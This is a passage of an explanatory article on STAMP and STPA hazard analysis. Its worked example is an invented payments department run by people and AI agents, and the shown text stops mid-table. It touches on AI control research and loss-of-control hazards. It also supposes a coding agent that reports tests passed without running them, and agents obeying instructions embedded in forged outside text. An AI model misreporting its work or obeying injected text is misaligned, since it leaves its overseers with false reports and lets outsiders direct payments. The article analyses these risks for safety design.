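# STAMP and STPA: analysing hazards in organisations where people and AI agents share control

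## Accidents as failures of control

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as the result of inadequate control over a system's behaviour, whether or not any part of the system broke. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the model in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and developed it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis procedure based on STAMP, used to find the ways a system could do harm before it does any. Leveson reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that its main users are in aviation, defence and car-making. STPA does not depend on machinery, and it applies equally to an organisation in which people and AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps and act through software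 tools) instruct one another, approve one another's work and check the results.

### Tracing accidents to broken parts

The older methods assume that accidents happen because something fails. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. A fault tree works backwards from the accident. The analyst asks what would have to go wrong to produce it and joins the answers with AND (all of these must happen) or OR (any one is enough), until the branches end in failures of single parts. If those failures are independent, the chance of them all happening is found by multiplying their individual chances. This is why engineers add backup parts such as a second pump. If two pumps each have a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of both failing that year is 0.0001.

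Failures that a risk calculation treats as independent may be linked. In their introductory STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system of fans and valves to draw smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it. Multiplying the probability of a battery malfunction by the probability of a smoke-removal failure would greatly underestimate the chance of both happening, because the first caused the second.

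A careful analyst can add a shared cause to a fault tree, but it is harder to see what to add when nothing failed. Leveson's 2004 paper describes such a case at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave everything as it was and sound the alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as its requirements specified. The catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the water flow. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the air.

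The sensor and the software both worked, so more reliable versions of either would have produced the same release. An FMEA has no row for a component that does what its specification requires at a bad moment. Leveson complains that many fault trees fill this gap with a box marked "Software Fails", which gives a designer no useful information.

*Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned losses that people will not accept. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable, but ignoring it sometimes prevents an accident.

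Another weakness of explaining accidents as chains of events is that somebody has to choose the chain. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines 757 approaching Cali, in Colombia, asked to fly by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and a pilot typed R into the flight computer. R was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes those two events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them. These include that the pilots skipped a check, that the chart labelled Rozo "R" while the computer required "ROZO", that the computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, that the airline had not trained its crews on duplicate codes, and that there was no international standard for navigation databases. Each explanation is logically complete, so an investigator looking for someone to blame can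 stop at the pilot.

### Constraints, and what "control" means

STAMP treats safety as a property of a whole system. Examining a valve can show whether it is reliable, but whether it is safe depends on what it is connected to and when it opens. The model's basic unit is therefore the safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to avoid a dangerous state. STAMP explains an accident as a failure to enforce one of these constraints adequately.

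For the English reactor, the system-wide constraint is a temperature limit. Once the designers choose to cool the reactor with a condenser, the constraint narrows to having water flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst goes in. If a computer controls the valves, its software must therefore open the water valve before the catalyst valve. (A usable version would also state a minimum flow rate, because water was flowing in the accident, but too slowly.) Nobody had given the software this constraint. It had a rule about faults that was reasonable for most of them.

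In STAMP, control means anything that constrains behaviour. In her lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson includes physical interlocks and fail-safe designs, maintenance and operating procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts, workplace culture and self-interest. A manager who sets objectives and lets staff choose the method is also exercising control, even without close supervision. AI control research uses the term more narrowly, for measures meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if the system is working against its overseers, such as monitoring its actions or restricting what it can access. Those measures are also controls in Leveson's sense, as are spending limits, training courses and laws.

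### The control loop

Leveson borrows from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby four requirements for controlling a process: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it, and a way to find out its state. In the basic control loop, a controller (a person, team, program or AI agent) sends control actions to a controlled process and gets feedback from it. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, meaning its beliefs about the process or, in simple software, the values stored in variables. It then uses the model to choose its next action, following a control algorithm or, if the controller is a person, habits and decision rules.

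NASA's Mars Polar Lander is an example of a control loop failing. The spacecraft reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact after its descent. Its computer controlled the descent engines, which had to stop as soon as the lander was on the ground. This account follows John Casani's *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000), in which he told Congress what the review board he chaired had found.

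The feedback came from a magnetic sensor in each of the three legs. When the legs unfolded, with the lander still attached to its parachute, the movement could set off a brief false touchdown signal. The software accepted a signal as real if it lasted for two consecutive readings, and in tests most of the false ones did. From then on the process model was wrong, because the software had recorded a touchdown while the lander was still in the air. At a height of 40 metres, the control algorithm began using that record to decide whether to cut the engines, and the control action, cutting them, followed at once. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second, and Martian gravity accelerated it to about 22 by the time it hit the ground (√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22), compared with the 2.4 it was built to land at.

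The rule for cutting the engines was sound, but it was applied before the lander had reached the ground. Leveson holds that accidents involving software or human decisions usually happen this way, with a sensible decision based on a false picture of the process.

The story is a reconstruction. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out six other explanations, although it found the evidence for early engine shutdown compelling. The claim that nothing failed is also less certain than teaching material suggests. In the slides of his *STPA Introduction* (2024), John Thomas says that every component performed as designed, but Casani told Congress that the software was supposed to ignore early signals and that this "was not properly implemented". An account in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's partly reconciles the two. The software was required to ignore false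 signals, but the requirement did not describe the ones the legs produce, and the designers did not allow for them. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), neither the software specification nor the test plans called for a check that the software was immune to such signals. Whether the software "failed" therefore depends on which sentence of the requirements it is judged against, but the same constraint was missing either way, which counts in STAMP's favour.

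The older tools might have helped. The review board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, noted that nobody had formally drawn a fault tree for the whole spacecraft, and recommended that future projects use one "or a similar method". An analyst who wrote "engines stop too early" near the top of such a tree would have had a decent chance of tracing the problem to the leg sensors. Leveson and Thomas go too far when they say that methods of this family cannot identify such causes. It is more defensible to say that a search for failures gives analysts no reason to re-examine a signal that the engineers already regard as normal.

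### Managers, companies and regulators

The people above the computer are also part of a control loop, since they decide what the software must do and how to test it. JPL's board found that the project never tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration. The project also chose not to transmit data during the descent, because its budget was tight and it would fund only work that directly helped the lander to land. Senior managers agreed. The board judged this decision defensible for a single mission but not for NASA, which was sending a series of landers and needed the feedback to improve the next one.

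In Leveson's general model, each level of a hierarchy sets constraints on the level below and needs reports on whether they are being met. Legislatures pass laws and fund regulators; regulators, insurers and courts constrain companies; companies set policy and budgets for managers, who write instructions for the people operating the equipment. There are two such hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for running it. They have to communicate because a manufacturer's safety analysis depends on assumptions about use that only the operator can check. A level can fail by setting no constraint, communicating it badly, not enforcing it, or not learning that the level below has stopped observing it. The higher levels also respond slowly. A standard can take years to change, so when technology changes quickly, people at lower levels may have to fill the gap themselves.

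Leveson's 2026 paper analyses an accident in which people across much of such a hierarchy held the same false belief. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded while operators were restarting it after a change of catalyst. The procedure was to warm the reactor with ethylbenzene. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them. The ethylbenzene did react, and gas built up. A protective system that closed to keep liquid out of the flare also shut the gas in, and the pressure relief devices could not cope with the resulting rise in pressure.

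Other Shell plants had already experienced similar incidents with the changed catalyst, but without explosions. Leveson could not establish from the official report whether the news never reached Moerdijk or people there thought it did not apply to them. The Dutch regulators mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. Nobody at any level received and acted on the feedback that would have corrected the belief.

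### AI agents in the hierarchy

"Controller" and "controlled process" are roles, and the same thing can have both. In Leveson and Thomas's example, aircraft automation commands and monitors the aircraft's physical systems, and also takes commands from the flight crew and reports to them.

An AI agent can also be a controller. Suppose an engineer asks a coordinating agent (one that assigns work to other agents and checks or combines their results) to change a large program, and it divides the job among several coding agents. The engineer controls the coordinating agent, which controls the coding agents, which control the code. The coordinating agent's process model comes largely from what the coding agents report. If one of them reports that the tests have passed when it never ran them, the coordinating agent, like the lander's computer at 40 metres, is about to take a reasonable step based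 on false information.

The engineer, too, both controls and is controlled. A manager decides which changes may go out without review. If the company has another AI agent review changes and lets it refuse them, that agent acts as a controller during review, and the engineer's work is what it controls.

Leveson and Thomas state that an arrow on the diagram shows only that an instruction or a report can be sent, not that anyone will act on it. They add that much of the analysis consists of asking what happens when the instruction or report is missing, wrong or ignored. In 2004, Leveson rejected the argument that software which only advises a human is not safety-critical, because it still controls the process indirectly. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that only makes recommendations.

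Anyone who supervises automation needs a model of the process being controlled and a model of the automation itself. The second easily becomes out of date. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind kept the weight-on-wheels switches from activating, so the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and did not know that the software had not registered the landing. Short of runway, they applied high engine power to stop sooner. Because the reversers had not deployed, this drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. Leveson's 2026 paper predicts, in one sentence and without argument, that AI in process control will worsen the existing problems of supervising automation. That seems likely for AI agents generally, because their behaviour is harder to document in a manual than that of a thrust-reverser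 interlock.

### The model and the two methods

STAMP is a set of assumptions about why accidents happen, which analysts apply through two methods. They use CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP or, in Leveson's later papers, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) after an accident to find out why the existing controls did not prevent it, as Leveson did for Moerdijk. They use STPA to anticipate accidents in a system that may exist only as a sketch. Its advocates say that STPA finds more than the older methods do, a claim that has to be judged on the comparative tests.

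STPA has four steps:

1. The analysts agree with the stakeholders on the losses they will not accept, and on the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, a map of who or what controls what, by which actions and with what feedback.
3. They go through the control actions one at a time and ask in what circumstances giving each one, withholding it, mistiming it or keeping it up for the wrong length of time would lead to a hazard.
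4. They work out why a controller might do that, or why a safe action might have no effect, and turn the answers into requirements.

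## Defining the losses and drawing the control structure

The later steps of STPA cover only the losses and hazards listed in step one and the controllers drawn in step two. If the analysts forget a harm or leave out a supervisor, it stays out of the analysis until someone notices and goes back to add it.

The example from here on is an invented payments department where two people and three AI agents pay a company's suppliers. The finance manager sets the rules and can halt all payments. A human reviewer approves or refuses every payment above 10,000 euros. A coordinating agent reads incoming invoices and letters and assigns work to the other two agents. The records agent edits suppliers' bank details in the company's register, and the payments agent releases money through the company's bank. The records agent must follow a written procedure for any change of bank details: confirm the change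 with the supplier, using a phone number or address already on file, and then mark the new details as verified. The obvious danger is that someone could forge a letter on a real supplier's letterhead to get the company to pay into a new account.

### Losses and who bears them

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. Management, regulators or customers may also dictate some of the losses. In the payments department the company values its money, the suppliers want what they are owed, and both want suppliers' data to stay private:

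- L-1: The company loses money that it cannot recover.
- L-2: A supplier does not receive money that it is owed.
- L-3: Outsiders misuse suppliers' confidential data.

The definition of a loss should not include a cause. "Money lost through agent error" would leave out money lost because the reviewer approved the wrong invoice. The analysts should also write down what they have left out. This list omits the company's reputation, on the assumption that any serious damage to it would come through one of the three listed losses.

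Analysts can easily list only the losses that the system exists to prevent. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) work through an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags planned bombings. They list a single loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area. They want the agency to keep false alarms within limits, and one row of a later table mentions people affected by them, but they don't list wrongful accusation as a loss. Under their list, flagging too many people matters only if it helps a real bomber get through. The people whose messages the agent reads are stakeholders too, and asking what they value would have added a second loss.

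### The boundary

Leveson and Thomas say the most useful system boundary includes the parts that the system's designers have some control over. A nuclear plant's engineers cannot control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind is part of the environment.

The department's boundary includes the two people, the three agents, the supplier register and the outgoing payments. Suppliers, fraudsters and the bank are outside it. So is the vendor that trains the agents' underlying model, because the company can configure or replace the agents but cannot retrain them. The vendor's updates still reach the department, so the analysts should record them as an outside input.

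*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, gives practical advice on keeping the task manageable. Analysts can leave out special operations such as maintenance and restarts, or analyse them separately, as long as they decide this deliberately, consult people who know the system, and record the decision. Berger warns that isolating a case entirely from its surroundings can make the analysis invalid. The guide also has analysts list the operating conditions at this stage, whereas Leveson and Thomas introduce them at step three. Listing them earlier takes little work and affects where analysts draw the boundary. For the payments department, the list would include month-end, when invoices pile up, days when the reviewer is away, and the first week after the vendor updates the model.

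For AI companies, the choice of boundary becomes a dispute about whose interests count. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse a generic AI company that uses coding agents on its own software, and draw the boundary around the company. Their six losses are all the company's: intellectual property, adherence to its own ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its code and infrastructure. They accept that this appears to understate the stakes, but argue that society is a separate, higher-level stakeholder and that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to yield usable requirements.

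That is a good argument for a narrow boundary but a weaker one for a narrow list of losses. The nuclear plant's engineers can draw their boundary around the plant and still count deaths in the city. Barrett and colleagues likewise draw theirs around a chat-monitoring system and count a bombing in the street. An AI company could keep its own boundary and add "people outside the company come to harm" to its list. This would affect priorities, because STPA ranks its findings by the losses they lead to. Carlucci and colleagues observe that a stolen model is an intellectual-property loss to the company and may mean uncontrolled proliferation for everyone else, so a company that lists only the first loss would rank the theft as a commercial problem.

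Analysing at the level of society makes sense when the control actions belong to regulators, legislatures or courts. The whole company is then one box in the diagram, and the analyst asks what the regulator can order and what it finds out. A ministry deciding what powers to ask for would need this analysis, but a company's safety team would get little from it because the team can change almost nothing in the diagram.

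### Wording the hazards

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas build each one from the name of the system, the condition to prevent and a link to the losses:

- H-1: The department releases money to unverified bank details. [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: The department leaves a valid invoice unpaid after its due date. [L-2]
- H-3: The supplier register is open to people without authorisation. [L-1, L-3]

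H-1 is the main hazard. It does not always end in a loss, since the unverified account may turn out to be the supplier's own. It counts as a hazard because in the worst case the account belongs to a fraudster, and by then the department can no longer choose the outcome. "A fraudster sends a forged letter" would not qualify, because the department cannot prevent it. Nor would "the register contains bank details", which could contribute to a loss but is a state the department needs in order to work. (Leveson and Thomas make the same point about an aircraft being in flight.)

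They also advise against using the word "unsafe" to define a hazard, because that is circular, and suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

Analysts have to work down from the whole system. *Engineering a Safer World* illustrates this with an automatic door. Someone who studies only the door will worry that it might close on a person. Other dangers depend on where the door is: in a burning building it might not open, and on a train it might open between stations. Similarly, someone who studies only the records agent will see entering an account number wrongly as its typical error. They would have to look at the whole department to see that entering a number correctly from a forged letter is worse.

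According to the same book, there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree to avoid. Sometimes an authority chooses the hazards. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires producers of nuclear weapons to consider four, one of which is inadequate security. Most developers have to agree on a list with their customers.

### From hazards to constraints

Turning a hazard round gives a safety constraint:

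- SC-1: The department must release money only to verified bank details. [H-1]
- SC-2: The department must pay every valid invoice by its due date. [H-2]

Writing these constraints side by side exposes conflicts. If a supplier changes banks the day before an invoice falls due, the department may be unable to satisfy both constraints. Leveson's train example has a similar conflict, because the doors must open only at a platform but must also let people out anywhere in an emergency. Her first constraint therefore includes an explicit exception for emergencies. The finance manager should decide in advance that SC-2 gives way, or an agent instructed to pay on time will decide for the company which constraint to break.

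A constraint should also leave the solution open. Having the records agent phone the supplier is one way to meet SC-1, and asking the bank to match the account number to the supplier's name is another. A constraint that required the phone call would rule out the bank check before anyone had compared the two.

A second level of constraint states what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway:

- SC-1b: If the department has released money to unverified bank details, it must detect this and stop or recall the payment before the recipient can withdraw it. [H-1]

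This level is worth writing because it usually requires information that the first does not. SC-1 can be enforced by checking the register before a payment, but enforcing SC-1b means promptly comparing completed payments with the verification records, which nobody in the department does. Carlucci and colleagues add an informal third level for recovery after a loss. For example, if an AI system has used permissions it should not have had, the company must find what it did, remove the permissions and undo the changes. In the payments department, this would mean tracing every other payment to the same account and paying the real supplier.

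For a larger analysis, Leveson and Thomas suggest breaking a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what the system has to control to prevent it. For H-1 there are two such things, the record and the release:

- H-1.1: The register shows bank details as verified when nobody has confirmed them.
- H-1.2: The department releases money while a change of bank details is awaiting confirmation.

### Losing control of an AI system

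Barrett and colleagues report two views on where loss of control over the AI itself belongs in these lists. In the more common view, it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. In the other, which they attribute to Gomez, it is a psychological harm in itself, which people should prevent regardless of what else follows.

Carlucci and colleagues list "loss of human agency or control" over the company's code and infrastructure as a loss. But they define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm, which is a good description of a hazard. The choice made little difference to the coverage of their analysis, because all eight of their hazards also lead to loss of reputation and would remain if loss of control were removed from the losses.

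Whether loss of control counts as a loss in itself could matter elsewhere. If stakeholders value control for its own sake, a gradual decline in people's ability to intervene needs a constraint even when nobody can say what damage would result. This is useful for systems whose worst effects are hard to foresee. But STAMP already explains accidents by inadequate control, so nearly every hazard leads to this loss, and linking hazards to it no longer helps analysts tell them apart. Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards, and seven of them lead to it.

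A workable test is to ask the stakeholders whether they would object to losing control even if nothing else went wrong. A government might well say yes about its armed forces. The payments company would be worried about its money, so here loss of control is a hazard:

- H-4: The department cannot stop the release of money. [L-1]

Under its second-level constraint, if the department cannot stop payments, the company must be able to block them without relying on the agents.

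### Deriving the control structure

Step two starts from the constraints. Leveson and Thomas assign the controllers responsibilities that together would enforce them, then work out which control actions those responsibilities require. They derive the process model from what each controller must believe to act correctly, and the feedback from what information would keep those beliefs accurate. In one of their examples, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect that the aircraft is skidding.

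The table does the same for the payments department. Its last column lists the feedback each controller gets now, which is not always the feedback it needs.

| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | What it must know | Feedback it gets now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Set the payment rules; stop payments when something is wrong | Gives rules to the reviewer and the coordinating agent; orders the payments agent to halt or resume | Whether payments follow the rules; whether a halt has worked | A weekly summary written by the coordinating agent |
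| Human reviewer | Refuse large payments that break the rules | Approves or refuses payments above 10,000 euros, by a decision sent to the payments agent | Whether the invoice is valid; whether the bank details are verified | A request from the coordinating agent with the invoice, the sum and the supplier's name |
| Coordinating agent | Get valid invoices paid on time and within the rules | Tells the records agent to change details; tells the payments agent to pay | Which invoices are valid; whether details are verified; what the other agents have done | Free-text reports from the other two agents |
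| Records agent | Keep the register correct; confirm changes with suppliers | Edits bank details; marks them as verified | Whether the supplier really asked for the change | The supplier's reply; the edited entry |
| Payments agent | Release approved money to verified details | Releases money through the bank | Whether the payment has approval; the current bank details and their status | The register entry; the bank's confirmation |

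On a diagram, the finance manager is at the top, with the reviewer and the coordinating agent side by side below. The records agent and the payments agent come next, and the register and the outgoing payments they act on are at the bottom. Control actions point down and feedback points up. The reviewer and the coordinating agent both have authority over the payments agent, and the manager can halt it directly, skipping a level. Leveson and Thomas allow both arrangements, and step three covers what can go wrong with them.

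The lowest level can be data rather than a machine. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) mentions an application to Google Maps, where the controlled process is a virtual map made purely of data. The supplier register is a controlled process of the same kind.

The table shows several problems even before step three. The reviewer is supposed to stop payments to unverified details but does not see whether anyone has verified them. The finance manager learns how the agents are doing from a summary that one of them writes. After ordering a halt, the manager gets no confirmation that it worked. No person looks at payments below 10,000 euros.

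It can be hard to decide which way an arrow points, because feedback also makes things happen. Leveson and Thomas look for purpose, supervision and authority. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but pilots do not supervise the airspace and cannot give controllers orders, so the declaration is feedback. If the payments agent reports that the account is short of money and the finance manager tops it up, the agent has not controlled the manager. A mistake here seldom ruins the analysis, because analysts examine missing and delayed feedback in step four and would find most of what they missed in step three.

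For people and departments, Leveson and Thomas also record authority and accountability alongside responsibility. The reviewer is responsible for refusing bad payments and has the authority to do so, but has no authority to open the register and check. *Engineering a Safer World* adds the circumstances that affect how well a controller can do its job, such as the reviewer's queue at month-end. In the same book, Leveson points out that social control structures often evolve without anyone designing them. The analysts therefore have to interview the staff and read the agents' logs to find out how the department works in practice. They should also show the draft to several people, because each may know only part of the structure.

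### Agents that both control and obey

One control structure can include very different controllers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a class of AI-assisted safety tools, and the controllers in its control structure include a language model, a layer of automated checks and an on-call engineer.

An agent that is both controller and controlled process, such as the coordinating agent, should appear once, with arrows above and below, and its entry should describe both roles. Splitting it into a "manager" box and a "worker" box would hide that both roles rely on the same beliefs. If the agent wrongly believes that a supplier's details are verified, it passes that mistake down in the instruction to pay and up in the summary to the finance manager, so the manager's information contains the same mistake.

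Each box stands for a role, and Leveson and Thomas advise labelling it by function rather than by the hardware or software that performs it. The three agents therefore have separate boxes even if they all run on the same model. The shared model belongs in a note beside the diagram, because a single flaw in it could affect all three agents at once.

### Instructions in free text

In an aircraft, the command to brake and the reading of wheel speed are different signals, whereas AI agents mostly send each other paragraphs of text. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a tool's output often joins the text the model is working from, where it can influence all later reasoning. Something sent as information can therefore end up acting as an instruction.

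Suppose the coordinating agent writes to the records agent: "Meyer GmbH has changed banks. Update the account as in the attached letter, which asks us to treat this as urgent." The message has at least three parts. "Update the account" is a control action, because the coordinating agent has authority to assign that work. "Meyer GmbH has changed banks" is a claim about the world, which may be false. The request for urgency comes from whoever wrote the letter, who is outside the boundary and has no authority over anyone in the department.

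The records agent might reply, "Done and verified. Please release the outstanding invoice." The second sentence is phrased as a command, but the records agent has no authority to order payments, so the diagram shows the whole reply as feedback with a request attached.

The analyst should classify each part of a message by its sender's authority and purpose, whatever its wording. A single channel may therefore need several arrows, with text from outside shown separately as an input from its original source. Step four has to consider whether an agent respects the authority shown, including the possibility that it obeys instructions in outside text.

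Leveson and Thomas warn against labels as broad as "Commands" in a control structure. Carlucci and colleagues list "chat commands" as one of the ways an engineer controls a coding agent, but assigning a task, correcting it and cancelling it can each go wrong in different ways. With separate labels, the analyst would have to consider each one.

### Policies that nobody owns

Whoever can change the written procedure for confirming bank details also controls the records agent. The diagram should show that person or team as the controller, rather than the procedure, because a document cannot receive feedback or detect that half the phone numbers on file are out of date.

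In the payments department, the finance manager assumes that the IT team wrote the procedure when it installed the agents, and the IT team assumes that finance wrote it. The analysts should put "absent" in place of the controller's name, as Carlucci and colleagues do for policies whose owners they could not find in AI companies' published documents. A plausible guess such as "finance" would make the diagram look complete and remove one of its more useful findings. Carlucci and colleagues caution that failing to find an owner in the public record does not prove that the company has none. Analysts who work for the company can ask, and if everyone they ask names somebody else, the procedure has no owner.

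An agent's standing instructions need the same treatment. Someone wrote the coordinating agent's instruction to pay invoices on time, and someone may have edited it since. If the finance manager sets the rules but an engineer words them for the agents, the engineer is a controller too.

### How much detail to include

Leveson and Thomas start with few boxes and add more later. An analyst can first show two or three pilots as one "flight crew", and dozens of switches and levers as one command to climb. Step three needs only one controller, one control action and one controlled process. Berger recommends adding detail only where the scope calls for it and leaving less relevant parts as plain boxes. According to the MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), the SAE standard sets out what an analysis requires, with an appendix on applying the steps at different levels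 of abstraction, and leaves the method to a companion document, J3187.

The analyst still has to decide how much detail to draw. A reasonable rule is to split a box when its parts can hold different beliefs or have different powers. A single box called "AI system" would be too coarse for the payments department, because the records agent may know that a change is still unconfirmed while the payments agent does not, and H-1.2 arises from that difference. The analyst can leave the software tools inside the payments agent off the diagram until a later step gives a reason to examine them. This saves work, because each control action on the diagram requires four questions in step three and a search for causes in step four.

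Two competent teams will still draw different control structures. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this about their own analysis, and add that the method opens such judgements to inspection but does not eliminate them. Reviewers can inspect those judgements only if the analysts have recorded them along with the diagram.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake in step one is to write a cause instead of a hazard. "The records agent invents an account number" is a cause, because it names a component and covers only one route to the harm. The same harm could also come from a forged letter, a misdirected edit or a careless human. Analysts can catch this mistake by asking whether the harm could still happen if the named component worked perfectly.

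Experienced analysts make this mistake too. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that identifying hazards is usually not difficult, yet the hazard she gives for NASA's management is "poor engineering and management decision making leading to a loss". By the later handbook's standard that is a cause, and "poor" is no more informative than "unsafe". Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard that only automated components filter critical monitoring data before people see it. That is a real problem, but it is a defect in feedback, which steps two and four are meant to find. The guides disagree about what a hazard can refer to. Berger allows any element of the system, while Leveson and Thomas insist on the system as a whole. Leveson and Thomas's rule is safer for a first list, and sub-hazards can be more specific later.

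In step two, engineers often present a data-flow diagram as a control structure. For the payments department, it would show an invoice passing through the three agents and leaving as a bank transfer, with arrows labelled "invoice data" and "API call". The reviewer would appear as a stage in the process, and the finance manager might not appear at all, since no invoice passes through that office. If nobody can say, for a given arrow, who has authority over whom and what the sender is trying to achieve, the diagram shows data flow rather than control, and step three has no control actions to analyse.

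Control actions without feedback are easier to spot, because they show up as a downward arrow with no return or an empty cell in the table. The analysts then have to find out whether they left the feedback out of the drawing or the department lacks it. If the finance manager does get confirmation of a halt, the drawing is wrong and they should correct it. If not, they have found a gap in the department's feedback, and they must not add the arrow just because it ought to exist. A few of these gaps are harmless. Leveson and Thomas note that a controller may be able to follow what it is doing by watching another process further along.

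Leaving supervisors outside the boundary limits what the analysis can recommend. If the diagram starts at the coordinating agent, analysts will treat the 10,000-euro threshold as fixed and leave the agents to deal with a fraudster who sends invoices for 9,900 euros. Every remedy will then be a better instruction to an agent or a reminder to the reviewer. Including the finance manager shows that the threshold is a control action that somebody chose and can change. The finance manager also has a superior, who decides how many reviewers the department can afford. The payments example leaves that person out, but analysts studying a real department would have to explain why they stopped there.

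## Finding unsafe control actions, singly and in combination

In step three, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which Leveson and Thomas define as those that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under the worst surrounding conditions. The definition specifies a context because designers would not include an action that was dangerous in every context. Releasing money, for example, is the payments agent's job and is unsafe only in some contexts.

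### The four types

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Each has an example in the payments department:

- Not giving it. UCA-1: The payments agent does not release money when a valid invoice is due, the supplier's bank details are verified and any approval it needs has arrived. [H-2]
- Giving it. UCA-2: The payments agent releases money when the supplier's bank details are unverified. [H-1]
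- Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order. UCA-3: The reviewer approves a payment after the invoice's due date. [H-2]
- Keeping it up for too long or stopping it too soon. UCA-4: The finance manager keeps payments halted after the reason for the halt has gone, when invoices are falling due. [H-2]

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration. In the department, the finance manager gives separate orders to halt and to resume, and neither has a duration of its own. The analyst could therefore write UCA-4 as an order to resume that comes too late. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's brakes to show that both ways of writing it cover the same problem.

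Actions with adjustable settings need several entries under "giving it". An aircraft's brake controller can brake when it should not, brake too weakly, or brake harder on one side than the other, and Leveson and Thomas list each separately. Similarly, an agent releasing a payment can get the sum or the destination wrong. If an invoice is for 40,000 euros, paying 4,000, paying 400,000, and paying 40,000 into the wrong account are three errors with different remedies.

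Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete", which is right for a single action. A controller either gives the action or does not, and an action that is given has a start, perhaps an end, and perhaps some settings, so there is no fifth type. But the proof does not guarantee that the analyst has thought of every context, or help the analyst find two actions by different controllers that cause harm only in combination.

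### Writing an entry

The five parts of a well-formed entry are the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the linked hazard. In UCA-2, these are the payments agent, "gives", the release of money, "when the supplier's bank details are unverified", and H-1.

Beginners often write the outcome where the context should be. "The payments agent releases money, causing a loss to fraud" does not specify when the agent should have withheld the money. Another common mistake is to describe what the controller believes. "The payments agent releases money when it wrongly believes that the details are verified" gives one possible cause of UCA-2, but causes belong in step four. The context must describe the actual conditions, so that the entry also covers an agent that knows the details are unverified and pays anyway.

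The analyst should keep an entry even if a safeguard exists. Suppose the bank blocks transfers when the account holder's name does not match the supplier's. UCA-2 stays on the list because the bank's check might fail, or the fraudster might have opened an account in a similar name. STPA is a worst-case method, and the company would want the payments agent to behave properly even with a good check in place.

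Inverting an unsafe control action gives a constraint on one controller. For example, the payments agent must not release money when the supplier's bank details are unverified. SC-1 is similar, but it applies to the whole department and does not specify which controller is responsible.

Finding unsafe control actions (UCAs) takes patience. A Boeing team that used STPA for experimental flight tests had little trouble with the losses, the hazards and the control structure, but *Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain* (Wijayratne, 2024) reports that "each time developing the UCAs felt grueling". The team began using timing diagrams to picture the possibilities and generating UCA entries automatically.

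### Contexts as combinations of values

Automatic generation needs a more formal definition of a context. Thomas (2013) provided one in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, because analysts had until then applied STPA without a rigorous procedure. He breaks each context into variables from the controller's process model, each with a set of possible values. A context is then one combination of values, and a context table lists all the combinations for one control action.

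Three yes/no variables matter most when the payments agent releases money: whether the supplier's bank details are verified, whether the sum is above the 10,000-euro limit, and whether the reviewer has approved the payment. They give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts.

| Context | Details verified | Above the limit | Approved | Releasing the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Safe |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Safe |
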